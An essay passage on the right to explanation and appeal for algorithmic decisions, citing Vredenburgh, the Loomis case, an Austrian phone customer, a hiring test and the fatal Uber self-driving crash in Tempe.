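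People who want to contest a decision need both an explanation and a way to appeal. Vredenburgh points out that someone who knows why she lost her benefits can't do anything about it without an appeals process, and that such a process is of little use to people who can't tell whether they should appeal. Loomis got his appeal but never saw the formula. CK, the Austrian phone customer, won the right to an explanation and then spent years trying to get one.

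Sometimes the better remedy is to make the decision matter less. Vredenburgh gives the example of a good that people can reach by only a few routes, where everyone needs detailed advice to get it. Opening more routes may help them more than better advice. For instance, an employer could let applicants without the certificate take a practical test, so that the 4 points would no longer decide who gets an interview.

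All of this assumes that someone can still correct the decision. A court can release a defendant and an employer can reconsider an applicant, but no appeal or explanation could have helped Elaine Herzberg after the Uber car hit her in Tempe. Before the car went on a public road, she needed Uber to test whether its software could handle a person crossing away from a crosswalk.
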